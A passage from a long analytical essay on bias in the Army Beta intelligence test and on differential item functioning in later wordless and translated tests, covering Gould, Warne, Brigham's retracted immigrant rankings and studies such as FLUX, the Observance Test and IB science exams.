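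They are more convincing about the numerals. Most Beta takers were born in the United States, and many had been to school for at least a few years. Almost 70 percent of foreign-born draftees had lived in the country for more than five years, and over 30 percent for more than ten. Numerals probably baffled few of these men. But Digit Symbol allowed so little time that a man who recognized a 7 slightly more slowly than others would have lost points even though he knew what it was.

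Gould's own results weaken his complaint about speed. Most of his students failed to finish several subtests, yet 31 of the 53 earned an A, so a man could do well without finishing. Warne and colleagues add that the time pressure may have improved the test, since later research found that mental speed is an important part of intelligence. That may be right within a language group, but short time limits could have lowered one group's scores more than another's.

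### Instructions and zero scores

Gould was guessing about the men's fear, since nobody recorded how they felt. The army had also tried out the instructions several times on men with different levels of schooling and English. Gould quoted a complaint from Camp Hancock, Georgia, that men at the back of the room could not hear well enough to understand the instructions. He attributed the complaint to the camp's chief tester, but Warne and colleagues traced it to one of 14 officers whose opinions the camp commander had collected. None of the 14 had given the tests, and none of the other 13 reports was unfavorable.

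Gould also overstated the number of zeros. In one group of soldiers who could read English well enough to take the Alpha, 0.6 percent scored zero on Picture Completion and 9.7 percent on Geometrical Construction, and the average over the seven subtests was 5.1 percent. Warne and colleagues suggest that the subtests with many zeros were harder, and the army's pilot data support this. The army's psychologists had dropped some subtests because too many men scored zero. But the army did not publish the same figures for a more typical group of Beta takers, so we don't know how often men who knew no English scored zero on a subtest.

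On the total score, only 4.0 percent of men scored below 10 points and 2.6 percent below 5, so most men must have understood at least some of the subtests. Still, an overall percentage can hide a problem in a small group. Recent immigrants made up about a tenth of Beta takers. If every man who scored below 5 had been a recent immigrant, about a quarter of the recent immigrants would have scored that low. This extreme case almost certainly didn't happen, but we can't work out the actual share from the overall figure.

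### Evidence that the Beta measured something

Beta scores correlated 0.811 with Alpha scores and 0.727 with scores on the Stanford-Binet, the leading individual intelligence test of the time. The typical correlation with years of schooling was 0.55. Men with higher Beta scores also tended to have higher ranks and better ratings from their officers. Correlations this strong would be very hard to explain if most scores had reflected confusion. Gould quoted Boring against the test but did not mention that Boring said in the 1960s that the army tests had "predictive value."

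The Beta's two highest correlations were with the Alpha and the Stanford-Binet, which both required English. The best evidence that the Beta measured intelligence therefore comes from men who knew English and did not need a wordless test. Nobody could have calculated meaningful correlations with either test for men who knew no English.

Warne and colleagues also gave the Beta to 205 students at an American university that admits nearly all applicants. Total scores correlated 0.379 with self-reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and 0.143 with self-reported college grades. The reliability of the total score, which indicates how consistently the parts of a test rank the same people, was only 0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because college students differ less in ability than draftees did.

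The researchers had predicted that their students would do at least as well as Gould's, but only 14 percent earned an A, compared with 58 percent at Harvard. The gap helps their case, because Harvard students also have much higher admissions scores. We can learn little about language from the experiment, since it did not compare students who spoke different languages.

### One factor, but no comparison of groups

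If written numbers had been a serious obstacle, the three subtests that used them should have measured something partly separate from the other four. Warne and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, using their own students and two samples of soldiers from the army's records. They compared a model with one ability behind all seven subtests to a model with two related abilities, one for the subtests with numbers and one for the rest.

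| Sample | Correlation between the two abilities | Chance of so large a difference in fit if there is only one ability |
|---|---|---|
| 205 students | 0.842 | 15.3% |
| 693 soldiers | 0.975 | 14.4% |
| 1,102 soldiers | 0.975 | 2.6% |

The two models fit about equally well. In the largest sample, the comparative fit index was 0.950 with one ability and 0.951 with two. The two supposed abilities had a correlation of 0.975, so they were nearly identical among the soldiers. But neither model fit the soldiers' scores well by another common measure of misfit, RMSEA. Its values were between 0.099 and 0.121, and analysts usually want 0.08 or less.

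Warne and colleagues also prefer the one-factor model because the students' subtests had higher loadings in it, but this argument seems to rest on an error in their table. In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two subtests is the product of their loadings. The table gives loadings of 0.842 for Maze and 0.940 for X-O Series, which predict a correlation of about 0.79, but the actual correlation was 0.134. The printed numbers look like the share of each subtest's variance that the factor leaves unexplained. If so, the correct loadings are about 0.40 and 0.24, almost the same as in the two-factor model. The finding that the models fit about equally well does not depend on these loadings.

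Warne and colleagues analyzed each sample as a whole and did not compare the loadings and intercepts of English speakers with those of other men, so even a one-factor model that fit perfectly would not establish measurement invariance. A problem in a small group barely shows in a mixed sample. Suppose two subtests have a correlation of 0.70 among English speakers, who make up 95 percent of a sample, and no correlation among the remaining 5 percent. If the two groups have the same averages and spread on both subtests, the correlation in the whole sample is still 0.665.

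The soldiers may not have included many men who spoke no English. The larger set of subtest correlations, from 1,102 men, is on the same page of the army's report as the correlations with the Alpha and the Stanford-Binet. Both of those tests were given in English, so the 1,102 men were probably literate in English too.

### Men with the same schooling

The most direct comparison uses figures from the testing program's official report, *Psychological examining in the United States army* (Yerkes, 1921). The comparison covers only white men because the army psychologists reported Black and white recruits' results separately. *From the US Military to American Prisons* (Lollar, Hamilton and Woody, 2026) explains that they did so because they assumed the two groups were very different.

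Among men who had left school after fourth grade, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born on both the Alpha and the Beta. Among men with an eighth-grade education, the native-born scored 1.9 points higher on the Beta, out of 118. Warne and colleagues estimate this gap at 0.088 standard deviations, too little to change a typical man's grade. They conclude that language was probably not a problem for the least educated men.

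The result for the Alpha shows the flaw in this reasoning. The Alpha was a written test in English, so a man who did not know English was bound to do badly on it. If the foreign-born men's slightly higher scores showed that language was no barrier, they would show the same for the Alpha, which is absurd. Selection is a better explanation, because the army normally gave the Alpha only to immigrants who knew English well, and these men may have been unusually able.

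Selection could also distort the comparison on the Beta. An American with eight years of schooling who took it had probably struggled with reading or done badly on the Alpha, while an Italian with the same schooling might only have lacked English. If most of the men compared took the Beta for these reasons, the foreign-born men should have been more able on average. Yet they scored 1.9 points lower, which would mean the test disadvantaged them by more than 1.9 points.

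Equal schooling is also a poor stand-in for equal ability because pupils could leave school for different reasons. The army psychologists believed that more intelligent pupils tended to stay longer. A boy who left an Ohio school after fourth grade, while most of his classmates stayed, may have found the work hard. A boy in Calabria may have left at the same point because his village had no fifth grade. If the foreign-born men with four years of schooling were abler by a fifth of a standard deviation, or about four points on the Beta, and the silent instructions lowered their scores by four points, the two groups would have the same average. The bias could also go the other way, for example if four years at an Italian school taught more than four years at a rural American one.

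Finally, many foreign-born men spoke English. Some came from England, Scotland, Ireland or Canada, and others had learned the language in the United States. If language lowered the scores of only a third of the foreign-born men in the eighth-grade comparison, and nothing else separated the groups, the average gap of 1.9 points would mean that those men lost an average of 5.7 points.

### The records that a proper test would need

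To check the Beta for DIF, we would need each man's answer to every item, his first language and a measure of how well he knew English. The army tested more than enough men for this, since around 50,000 recent immigrants alone took the Beta.

The Army kept a card for each man, but the cards seem to have held too little information. Myers (1920), in *Intelligence of Troops Infected with Hookworm vs. Those not Infected*, compared 6,639 soldiers with hookworm, an intestinal parasite, with the same number without it. Myers took test results, age, years of schooling, rank and home address from the cards, and mentions neither first language nor answers to individual items. Such cards would let researchers compare the total scores of different groups, but not find out which items caused a difference. The completed test booklets would show every answer, but it is unclear whether any survive.

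Scores on the seven subtests alone would let analysts compare loadings and intercepts between language groups, if someone could sort the scores by language. Neither these scores nor the booklets would reveal a disadvantage that affected the whole test equally. Proctors were allowed to speak Italian and Russian, and this might offer the best clue to such a disadvantage. If the records showed which rooms had an Italian-speaking proctor, we could compare the Italian speakers in those rooms with Italian speakers elsewhere. The comparison would be rough, because the camps differed in other ways too.

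### Why did scores rise with years in the United States?

Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher on the army tests, and Yerkes devoted a chapter to the figures. The tests may have been biased against newcomers, who may have been as able as the others but found the tests harder because they knew less English and had seen fewer American objects. Alternatively, living in America may have increased the ability of the men who had been there longer. For example, a 28-year-old draftee who had spent 20 years in the country had arrived at age eight and had probably gone to an American school.

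The averages could also differ without any man's score having changed. Immigrants who did badly may have been more likely to go home, or the men who arrived earlier may have been abler from the start. In either case the difference would be impact, a real difference in ability, as it would be if American schools had made the men abler. All four explanations would produce the same averages. To separate them, the army would have had to retest the same immigrants after several years and also test those who left.

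Yerkes's report discussed several explanations, including the departure of less successful immigrants, and called for more research. According to Warne and colleagues, Yerkes endorsed the idea of real differences in intelligence between immigrant groups in one 1923 article but warned against ranking the groups in another that year.

### Brigham's ranking and its withdrawal

Carl Brigham had fewer doubts. His 1923 book compared about 12,000 foreign-born men with 81,000 native-born white Americans and 23,000 Black Americans, and ranked the foreign-born men by country of birth. England, Scotland, Holland and Germany came first, ahead of the United States, while Greece, Russia, Italy and Poland came last. Yerkes wrote in the foreword that the book offered "not theories or opinions but facts."

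Brigham explained the ranking by race. He divided Europeans into three supposed races, Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean, and estimated what percentage of each country's "blood" belonged to each. He admitted doing this as "a novice in the field of anthropology." He concluded that Nordics were the most intelligent and that immigration was lowering American intelligence. He also used race to explain why scores rose with years of residence, arguing that each wave of immigrants had been less able than the one before. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this interpretation in the magazine *Current History*, as JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* reported at the time.

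The ranking of countries is hard to separate from the effect of time spent in the United States. Brigham himself wrote that immigration from northwestern Europe had come earlier, and that large-scale immigration from southern and eastern Europe began around 1890. Men from the lowest-ranked countries had therefore usually lived in the United States for less time. Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist* makes this criticism and adds that Brigham knew well that length of residence and scores were linked.

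To check whether language explained the differences, Brigham split the Nordics into those from English-speaking countries and those from elsewhere. Even the second group scored higher than the Alpines and Mediterraneans, so he concluded that race, not language, explained the differences. But a German or a Swede who had lived in America for 15 years would usually have known more English than an Italian who had lived there for three. Both belonged to Brigham's non-English-speaking groups, so his comparison did not hold knowledge of English constant.

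Brigham also had to put men who had taken different tests on one scale. Most native-born men had taken the Alpha, while many immigrants had taken the Beta or an individual test. He used a "combined scale," which treated certain scores on the different tests as signs of the same ability. Matching Alpha scores to Beta scores requires men who can take both tests, and a man who knew no English could not usefully take the Alpha. The scale therefore assumed that a given Beta score meant the same thing for an Italian speaker as for an English speaker, which has to be shown before the two groups can be compared. The conversions were also hard to get right. Myers reports that army statisticians found their wartime conversions to be only "roughly accurate" and later worked on better ones.

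In 1930 Brigham withdrew the comparison in an article, *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*, and wrote that his own study had been "without foundation." He argued that the parts of the Alpha measured different abilities, so adding them into a single score made little sense, and treating that total as equivalent to a score on the Beta or an individual test made even less. He also wrote that a test in a particular language is suitable only for comparing people who have had the same opportunity to learn that language, which ruled out most comparisons between immigrants and native-born Americans.

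Brigham's main argument was about the Alpha and the combined scale, and it does not conflict with the later finding that one general factor accounts for most of what the Beta's subtests have in common. He did not compare Beta items between language groups, so his retraction does not establish how much, if at all, the Beta disadvantaged men who spoke no English.

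## Do later wordless tests work alike across language groups, and do they do better than translated tests?

Since the Army Beta, psychologists have given wordless tests to people whose first languages they knew, recorded every answer, and run the checks that nobody could run for the Beta. These tests mostly measure much the same ability in each language group, but some items show differential item functioning (DIF), even when they contain only abstract shapes. In the closest comparison available, a wordless test has a much smaller share of items with DIF than a set of translated science exams, but part of that advantage may come from how its developers selected the items.

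### How many wordless items shift?

South African companies and colleges have used the Observance Test to select applicants. Test-takers have eight minutes to complete 22 items, each showing five shapes or pictures, and must find the odd ones out. Data from 5,971 test-takers cover five first languages: Afrikaans (1,469 people), Northern Sotho (1,374), isiZulu (1,211), Setswana (1,153) and English (764). Most were applying to an educational institution, and 85 percent had completed grade 12 but no higher level.

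Analysts usually take the majority, or the group for which a test was originally intended, as the reference group (Huysamen, 2004, *Statistical and Extra-Statistical Considerations in Differential Item Functioning Analyses*). None of the five language groups was a majority here, and the analyst used logistic regression to compare every pair of groups on every item, for 220 comparisons in all, with the total score as the measure of ability. Nineteen of the 22 items showed statistically significant uniform DIF, but with so many people even small differences become significant. The difference exceeded 0.64 logits, the usual threshold for large DIF, in only 16 comparisons (7 percent).

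| Groups compared | Comparisons | Large DIF |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans with isiZulu, Setswana and Northern Sotho | 66 | 12 (18%) |
| English with isiZulu, Setswana and Northern Sotho | 66 | 2 (3%) |
| isiZulu with Setswana and Northern Sotho | 44 | 2 (5%) |
| Afrikaans with English, and Setswana with Northern Sotho | 44 | 0 |

Large DIF was six times as common in the comparisons with Afrikaans speakers as in those with English speakers. Perhaps the English speakers fell between the other groups. For example, if an item is 0.4 logits harder for isiZulu speakers than for English speakers, and 0.4 logits harder for English speakers than for Afrikaans speakers, only the 0.8-logit gap between isiZulu and Afrikaans speakers exceeds the limit. Some people may also have wrongly named English as their home language.

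Items 1, 2 and 3 were easier for Setswana speakers than for Afrikaans speakers with the same total score, and items 1 and 2 were also easier for Northern Sotho speakers. Six later items, between 13 and 21, were harder for speakers of at least one African language. The time limit could produce this pattern. People who work slowly lose points on the last items, so matching on total score pairs them with weaker test-takers from the other group, whom they outperform on the first items. But most of the later items also separated stronger from weaker test-takers more sharply than the first three did. When one group scores lower on average, such an item can seem biased against that group even if it is fair.

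On average, isiZulu speakers scored 14.1 points and Afrikaans speakers 16.6. Five items showed large DIF between these two groups, and all five were harder for the isiZulu speakers. Shifts of 0.64 logits on those items would lower an isiZulu speaker's total score by roughly 0.6 points, so they could explain only part of the 2.5-point gap. The rest could come from a real difference in ability, smaller shifts on other items, or a disadvantage on the whole test.

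The analyst also put all five groups in one model and measured how much knowing a person's language improved the prediction of their answers. Only one of the 22 items reached the study's limit of 0.02 on this measure, R². That limit may be too high, since Cichrová and colleagues propose 0.010 as the threshold for moderate uniform DIF, and nine items reach it. But their threshold is for comparisons of two groups, so it may not carry over exactly to five.

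The developers of another South African test, the Learning Potential Computerised Adaptive Test, looked for DIF before they chose their items. They wrote 270 items with abstract figures, in which pupils continued a series, completed an analogy or filled in a pattern. About 2,500 pupils in grades 9 and 11 at 41 schools answered them on paper. In each comparison of two groups, the developers used the three-parameter model to draw an item's curve for each group, then measured the area between the curves. They discarded any item whose area exceeded 0.5 in any of four comparisons.

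| Comparison | Average area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Black and white pupils | 0.33 |
| Speakers of African languages and speakers of English or Afrikaans | 0.23 |
| Grade 9 and grade 11 | 0.18 |
| Boys and girls | 0.17 |

The developers discarded 82 of the original 270 items, or 30 percent. About half of the 82 failed only for reasons other than DIF, such as discriminating poorly or being too easy to guess. About 42 items, or 16 percent of the original 270, had too much DIF. For 22 of these, the only problem was the difference between Black and white pupils, and for only three it was language alone. Among the discarded items, 26 favored speakers of African languages, 17 favored speakers of English or Afrikaans, and the others favored neither group consistently.

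Both South African tests removed words from the items. FLUX, a tablet test for third-graders in Luxembourg, was designed to remove them from the instructions too. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* (2025) describes how an animated fox demonstrates each task by pointing, smiling and mumbling. The fox first picks a wrong answer and gets a red frowning face, then picks the right one and gets a green smiling face. The children practice until they have solved the examples, then work at their own pace. Some language remained, because an administrator introduced the session in Luxembourgish and children could ask questions during practice.

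The developers tested 703 children from 35 schools and, after analyzing the answers, reduced the test to 132 items. These covered reasoning with figures and numbers, mental rotation and similar visual tasks, and short-term memory. About 60 percent of the children spoke neither Luxembourgish nor German at home. The developers checked each item for DIF by home language, parents' occupational status and gender, and called a difference medium above 0.43 logits and large above 0.64. Two items (1.5 percent) had large DIF and 24 (18.2 percent) had medium DIF. Experts inspected these items but found nothing in their content to explain the differences, so the developers kept them all.

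These percentages cover all three characteristics, so they overstate the effect of language. In some subtests, equal numbers of items favored each group, and the developers link these balanced effects to gender and social status. Thirteen other items had unbalanced effects. Three of them favored native speakers and three favored non-native speakers. Home language therefore seems to affect about six of the 132 items, or 5 percent.

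Chance may explain some of those six. If half of the children solve an item, the standard error of the difference between the two language groups is about 0.15 logits, so a fair item will rarely show a difference of 0.43. If nine in ten children solve it, the standard error is about 0.26 logits, and roughly one fair item in 20 will be flagged.

### Do whole wordless tests measure the same ability?

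Even if few items show large DIF, a test might draw on a different mixture of skills in each group. For the Observance Test, the analyst checked this by comparing the items' loadings between language groups with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 if the loadings in one group are exactly proportional to those in the other. Analysts usually take a value above 0.95 to mean that the factor is the same, and one below 0.90 to mean that it is different. The ten pairs of groups had values between 0.94 and 0.98.

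This is good evidence that the test measures broadly the same thing in all five groups. But the coefficient can stay high even if the loadings of one or two items differ greatly between groups, and it does not include the intercepts. A high coefficient therefore does not justify comparing the groups' average scores.

The test's reliability was also low, at 0.63 overall, 0.48 for Afrikaans speakers and 0.70 for isiZulu speakers. Most of the difference between the two groups arose because scores varied less among Afrikaans speakers, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, than among isiZulu speakers, with 3.2. The typical error in a single score, calculated from these figures, was similar in the two groups, at 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the difference in reliability is little evidence that the test works better in one language group. Among test-takers from the beverage industry, whose schooling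 ranged from primary school to university, the reliability was higher, at 0.80.

The Bildiren Non-Verbal Cognitive Ability Test, a Turkish test with 47 items made of geometric shapes and patterns, has passed a stricter check. Türkiye's education ministry has used it to screen hundreds of thousands of primary school pupils for gifted programs, so a bias against the country's Syrian refugees could keep many children out. *Researchers validate intelligence assessment across diverse demographic groups* (Petrova, 2025) reports that Ahmet Bildiren and Derya Akbaş analyzed the answers of 1,719 Turkish and Syrian pupils in Ankara. Judging by the model's overall fit, they found scalar invariance, which means that the items had equal loadings and equal difficulties in the two groups.

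When the researchers examined the items one by one, however, a few had moderate to large DIF between Turkish and Syrian pupils. The two results are compatible because a few shifted items hardly affect the fit of a model with 47 items. Suppose three items are 0.8 logits harder for Syrian pupils. If half of the Turkish pupils solve each of these items, 31 percent of equally able Syrian pupils would, which would lower a Syrian pupil's expected score by about 0.6 of a point out of 47.

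Petrova goes too far in writing that scalar invariance allows researchers to be confident that score differences reflect ability and not test bias. The model could not detect a disadvantage that affected every item equally, as stress or unfamiliarity with tests might. The study also compared ethnic groups, which are only a rough guide to language, and included fewer Syrian than Turkish pupils.

The German version of the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales (RIAS) has two verbal and two wordless subtests, so the two kinds can be compared in the same people. In the verbal subtests, people identify a thing from spoken clues or complete a verbal analogy. In the wordless ones, they find the picture that does not belong (Odd-Item Out) or the missing part of a picture (What's Missing?), much as army recruits did in Picture Completion. *Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences in the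 Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales* (Gygi, Fux and colleagues, 2016) compared 316 people in Switzerland and Germany who spoke German as a second language with 316 native speakers matched by sex and age. The most common first language among the second-language speakers was Turkish.

| Subtest | Native speakers' average | Second-language speakers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess What (verbal) | 53.1 | 44.3 | 8.8 |
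| Verbal Reasoning (verbal) | 53.4 | 45.6 | 7.8 |
| Odd-Item Out (wordless) | 52.2 | 48.0 | 4.2 |
| What's Missing? (wordless) | 51.6 | 47.6 | 4.0 |

The researchers fitted a model with two abilities, verbal and nonverbal, and found scalar invariance. The estimated gap was 1.01 standard deviations in verbal ability and 0.52 in nonverbal ability. When they fitted a model with a single general ability instead, scalar invariance failed, mainly because of Odd-Item Out.

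The table suggests that second-language speakers did better on Odd-Item Out than a model with one ability would predict from their verbal scores. Either Odd-Item Out was too easy for them or the verbal subtests were too hard, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. The verbal subtests are more likely to be biased, because they require good German. Gygi and colleagues advise examiners to compare the two groups only on the separate verbal and nonverbal scores, not on general intelligence.

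Even the comparison of nonverbal scores is weak, because it uses only two subtests. The gaps on these are almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.0 points, so in the model a difference in nonverbal ability can account for both. But trouble following instructions could also lower both scores by about four points. The researchers also could not adjust for social status, which they note tends to be lower among immigrants in these countries. The smaller gap on the wordless subtests fits the idea that removing words removes some of the disadvantage, but it does not show how much remains.

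### How many questions shift in translation?

In the RIAS study, people took a German test in their second language, much as an Italian recruit would have if the army had given him the Alpha. The usual alternative is to translate the test. The International Baccalaureate (IB), whose exam grades universities around the world use in admissions, translates its science exams from English into French and Spanish. In *Is Science Lost in Translation?*, McGrane, Kayton and colleagues looked for DIF in the 2019 physics, chemistry and biology exams. Each subject has a Standard Level and a Higher Level exam, so there were six exams, each with two translations.

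The researchers used a Rasch-based method and the same cut-offs as FLUX's developers. Of 1,489 comparisons between an English question and its translation, 367 (25 percent) showed moderate or large DIF.

| Exam | Students using the Spanish version | Spanish questions with moderate or large DIF | Students using the French version | French questions with moderate or large DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
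| Physics, Standard Level | 1,188 | 13% | 84 | 18% |
| Physics, Higher Level | 431 | 14% | 53 | 59% |
| Chemistry, Standard Level | 1,544 | 28% | 234 | 21% |
| Chemistry, Higher Level | 271 | 35% | 159 | 31% |
| Biology, Standard Level | 3,077 | 25% | 253 | 15% |
| Biology, Higher Level | 754 | 24% | 230 | 8% |

The highest figure, 59 percent for Higher Level physics in French, comes from only 53 students. If half of them answer a question correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.27 logits, so chance alone would push about one in eight fair questions past the 0.43-logit limit.

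A significance test should rule out most of these false alarms, but the one used here seems to have been too lenient. The analysis classed 14 of the exam's 39 multiple-choice questions as having small but statistically significant DIF. With 53 students, a gap has to be about half a logit to be significant, even without the stricter standard the researchers meant to apply because they were testing so many questions.

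The Spanish versions of the three Standard Level exams give a more trustworthy figure, because more than 1,000 students took each one. Of their 344 questions, 75 (22 percent) had moderate or large DIF, including 35 (10 percent) with large DIF, and chance can explain very little of this.

McGrane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the exams were highly comparable across the three languages, noting that most questions had little or no DIF. The moderate and large shifts across all 12 analyses were also almost evenly split, with 178 in one direction and 189 in the other. But their model subtracts the average difference between the groups before testing for DIF, so the remaining shifts must roughly balance even if the Spanish version of an exam is harder throughout.

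Other international tests have had similar problems. PISA compares 15-year-olds across countries, and McGrane and colleagues cite studies that questioned whether the English version of its science test was comparable with the Chinese, French and Arabic versions. They also cite a study that found differences in what the English and French versions of a TIMSS mathematics test measured.

### Why do translated questions become easier or harder?

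An accurate translation can still change a question's difficulty. A scientific term may be common in one language while its exact equivalent is rare in another, so students who know the science equally well do not understand the question equally well. Longer sentences and more complicated grammar can have a similar effect.

To find out which of these causes mattered, McGrane and colleagues asked ten experts who spoke two or three languages to compare translated IB questions with the English originals. The experts reviewed 71 to 79 translated questions from each of three exams, all of which had shown some DIF, and judged most of the translations highly comparable. The most common flaws were inaccurate wording and the loss of matching words or patterns within a question. The Higher Level chemistry exam had the most DIF of the three, yet the experts found its translations closer to the English.

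The experts' judgments about language did little to predict which questions had shifted. The researchers then used software to measure features of each text, such as word choice, sentence length and grammatical complexity, and trained statistical models to predict the DIF from the differences between language versions. For the questions that the experts had reviewed, the best model explained 11 percent of the variation in DIF. For a larger set that included questions from 2018, it explained 4 percent. The differences in wording that experts and software could measure therefore account for only a small part of the DIF.

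Marking could explain some of the rest. The IB did not translate its mark schemes, the examiners' instructions on which answers earn points, and McGrane and colleagues recommend studying whether this matters. Large DIF was more common in questions with written answers (13 percent) than in multiple-choice questions (9 percent), which need no judgment from an examiner. The difference is small, though, and could also arise because written answers demand more language from the student.

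Guessing can make a well-translated multiple-choice question look easier in the other language. In many of the exams, the multiple-choice questions that favored French or Spanish students tended to be hard and poor at separating stronger students from weaker ones. The French and Spanish students also scored lower on average, so they probably guessed more often on hard questions.

Suppose the typical English student is one logit below the difficulty of a four-option question, and the typical Spanish student is two logits below. Without guessing, 27 and 12 percent would answer correctly. If students who do not know the answer guess at random, these figures rise to 45 and 34 percent, which are about 0.5 logits apart instead of 1. The Rasch model does not allow for guessing, so if most other questions are too easy for guessing to matter, this one will seem about half a logit easier in Spanish,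 which is enough for moderate DIF even if the translation is perfect.

Students who take a test in different languages usually live in different countries and attend different schools. Language can be separated from country in Qatar, where some students took the 2019 TIMSS assessment in Arabic and others in English. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Validity of the TIMSS 2019 Computer Use Questionnaire*, Kızılçim and Çetin (2025) compared 1,891 students who answered in Arabic with 1,854 who answered in English. The 11 questions asked how often students used computers for schoolwork and how confident they were in using them. Loadings were equal in the two languages but intercepts were not, so the groups' averages were not comparable. Between England and Türkiye, where both country and language differed, even the loadings differed.

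This suggests that language and country each add to the problem. The evidence is indirect because the questionnaire did not measure ability, and the students in Qatar who answered in English may have differed from the others in more than language. Results for single questions also depended on the method. In Qatar, logistic regression showed mostly negligible DIF in the questions about how often students used computers, while a second method showed moderate to large DIF in several questions. For the logistic regression, Kızılçim and Çetin counted DIF as moderate only if R² rose by at least 0.13, almost four times the usual threshold of 0.035.

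### Do wordless tests do better?

Only some of these results are similar enough to compare. The table groups them by the rule for counting an item as shifted.

| Rule | Test | Groups | Share of items or comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.43 logits | FLUX (wordless) | Native and non-native speakers | About 5% |
| More than 0.43 logits | IB science, Standard Level (translated) | English and Spanish versions | 22% |
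| More than 0.64 logits | Observance Test (wordless) | Pairs of five first languages | 7% |
| More than 0.64 logits | IB science, Standard Level (translated) | English and Spanish versions | 10% |
| Area between curves above 0.5 | Learning Potential test (wordless) | Language, race, gender and grade together | 16% |

FLUX and the IB exams allow the closest comparison, since both analyses used Rasch-based models and the same cut-offs. The translated IB exams had about four times FLUX's share of shifted items. The wordless Observance Test has a much smaller advantage, with 7 percent of items shifted against 10 percent in the exams. The 7 percent figure also comes from a different method and averages over pairs of groups whose rates ran from zero to more than 18 percent. For isiZulu and Afrikaans speakers, five of the test's 22 items (23 percent) had large DIF, more than twice the rate in the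 translated exams.

The limit of 0.5 has no direct equivalent in logits, because the area between two curves depends on how sharply an item discriminates as well as on the shift in its difficulty. For the Learning Potential test, the share of items with too much DIF depended heavily on when they were counted. It was 16 percent before the developers discarded any items and zero afterwards, because they had removed every item above the limit.

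FLUX's developers also screened their items. They tried 445 items on 25 children, gave 371 to about 200 more, and then removed or changed some, partly because of DIF. A sample of about 200 could reliably reveal only large shifts, but the developers analyzed the items again after testing the 703 children, before settling on the final 132. Both rounds probably lowered the final count. The 2019 IB exams had been translated and reviewed, but McGrane and colleagues describe their study as the first to investigate whether the language versions were comparable.

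The test takers also differed. The Luxembourg children shared classrooms and teachers, whatever language they spoke at home. Many of the IB students who used different language versions lived in different parts of the world, and their schools may have taught some topics better than others. A question on a topic that Spanish-speaking schools had covered less thoroughly would show DIF even if it contained no words. A science exam must also use scientific terms, while the designers of a reasoning test can choose any shapes.

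A fair comparison would give the same two language groups both a wordless test and a translated one, and use the same method to count the shifted items in each before any are removed. The RIAS study came closest to using the same people for both, but everyone took its verbal subtests in German, so it compared wordless subtests with untranslated ones.

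## Why can a test without words still depend on language and culture?

People who take a wordless test must still understand what to do and read the drawings as the designers intended. Both abilities depend partly on what they have learned at home and at school. The cause of a problem need not be visible in the item, which may be why the experts who inspected FLUX's shifted items found nothing to explain the shifts.

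### Understanding the task

A test without words still needs instructions. Examiners can speak them in the test-taker's language, act them out (as in the Army Beta) or show a video (as in FLUX). But gestures and symbols have to be learned too. For example, an examiner might mark right practice answers with a check and wrong ones with a cross. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing* (Gonthier, 2022) says these marks mean nothing in many African cultures, so test-takers there would not learn from them which answers were right.

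Test takers' confusion may clear up after an item or two. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997) describe a test of spatial ability given to young people in Austria and Singapore. The first item was unexpectedly hard for the Singaporeans, which the researchers attributed to a difference in warming up. Once they removed that item, the others fit the Rasch model well. Van de Vijver and Tanzer also describe a computerized test for native and migrant children in the Netherlands that begins only when a child has solved all the practice exercises.

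### A sledge in Brasília

The SON-R is a Dutch intelligence test that examiners can give without spoken or written language. Its forerunner was designed for deaf children. Tellegen and Laros (2004), in *Cultural Bias in the SON-R Test*, gave three SON-R subtests to 83 children at two state schools in Brasília. The children picked out pictures that belonged to the same category, chose the missing parts of drawings (much as in the Beta's Picture Completion), and arranged pictures to tell a story.

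Whenever a child got an item wrong, the examiner asked whether the child recognized the pictures. The researchers repeated the first two subtests with 51 Dutch children. The table counts only children who failed the item.

| Picture | Brazilian children who did not recognize it | Dutch children who did not recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Washcloth | 36 of 38 | 0 of 12 |
| Sledge | 36 of 58 | 0 of 37 |
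| Bicycle handlebars | 23 of 42 | 0 of 28 |
| Electric outlet | 10 of 20 | 0 of 8 |
| Bolt of cloth | 7 of 56 | 27 of 41 |
| Stopwatch | 8 of 30 | 5 of 13 |

Brazilian outlets and handlebars look different from Dutch ones, and sledges are little used in Brasília. The stopwatch puzzled children in both countries, probably because the drawing was old-fashioned. If only the Brazilian children had been tested, their trouble with the stopwatch might have looked like another cultural problem.

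Tellegen and Laros also compared the Brazilian children's answers with those of 1,350 Dutch children. Of the 80 items, 19 showed statistically significant differential item functioning, with eight harder for the Brazilians and 11 harder for the Dutch. The subtest on pictures with missing parts had the most such items, 11 of 33. Scenes of hunting a rabbit, taking a bath and posting a letter were harder for the Brazilian children, while a football scene was harder for the Dutch.

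The researchers called an item biased if they could explain its DIF or if one group had significantly more trouble recognizing a picture. Fourteen items met this definition, ten favoring the Dutch children and four favoring the Brazilians. The researchers concluded that the disadvantage for Brazilian children was rather small. But they had explained six of the eight DIF items that favored the Dutch and only one of the 11 that favored the Brazilians. The ten-to-four split may therefore partly reflect which differences were easier to explain.

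### Learning to read a drawing

A familiar object can be hard to recognize in a picture. In an experiment that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, Scottish and Zambian children did equally well at sorting miniature models of animals and vehicles. When they sorted photographs of the same models, the Scottish children did better.

Artists suggest depth by shading objects, overlapping them and making distant ones smaller. Gonthier reviews evidence that viewers have to learn these conventions. The Beta's Cube Analysis relied on them heavily, since men had to count cubes hidden from view. Viewers can also misread lines meant to suggest movement. In one South African study, fewer than half of the Black participants understood them as intended, and many saw a snake or a trail of blood or water.

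Convention also determines which parts of a picture count as missing. A viewer has to distinguish parts the artist chose to leave out, such as the legs in a portrait that ends at the shoulders, from parts the viewer is supposed to identify as missing, such as a finger on a hand. The Beta's demonstrator had only a few samples to teach this difference.

### Seven steps through one matrix item

Abstract figures avoid the problem of sledges and bathtubs. The best-known test of this kind is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Here is an invented item of the same type:

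| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
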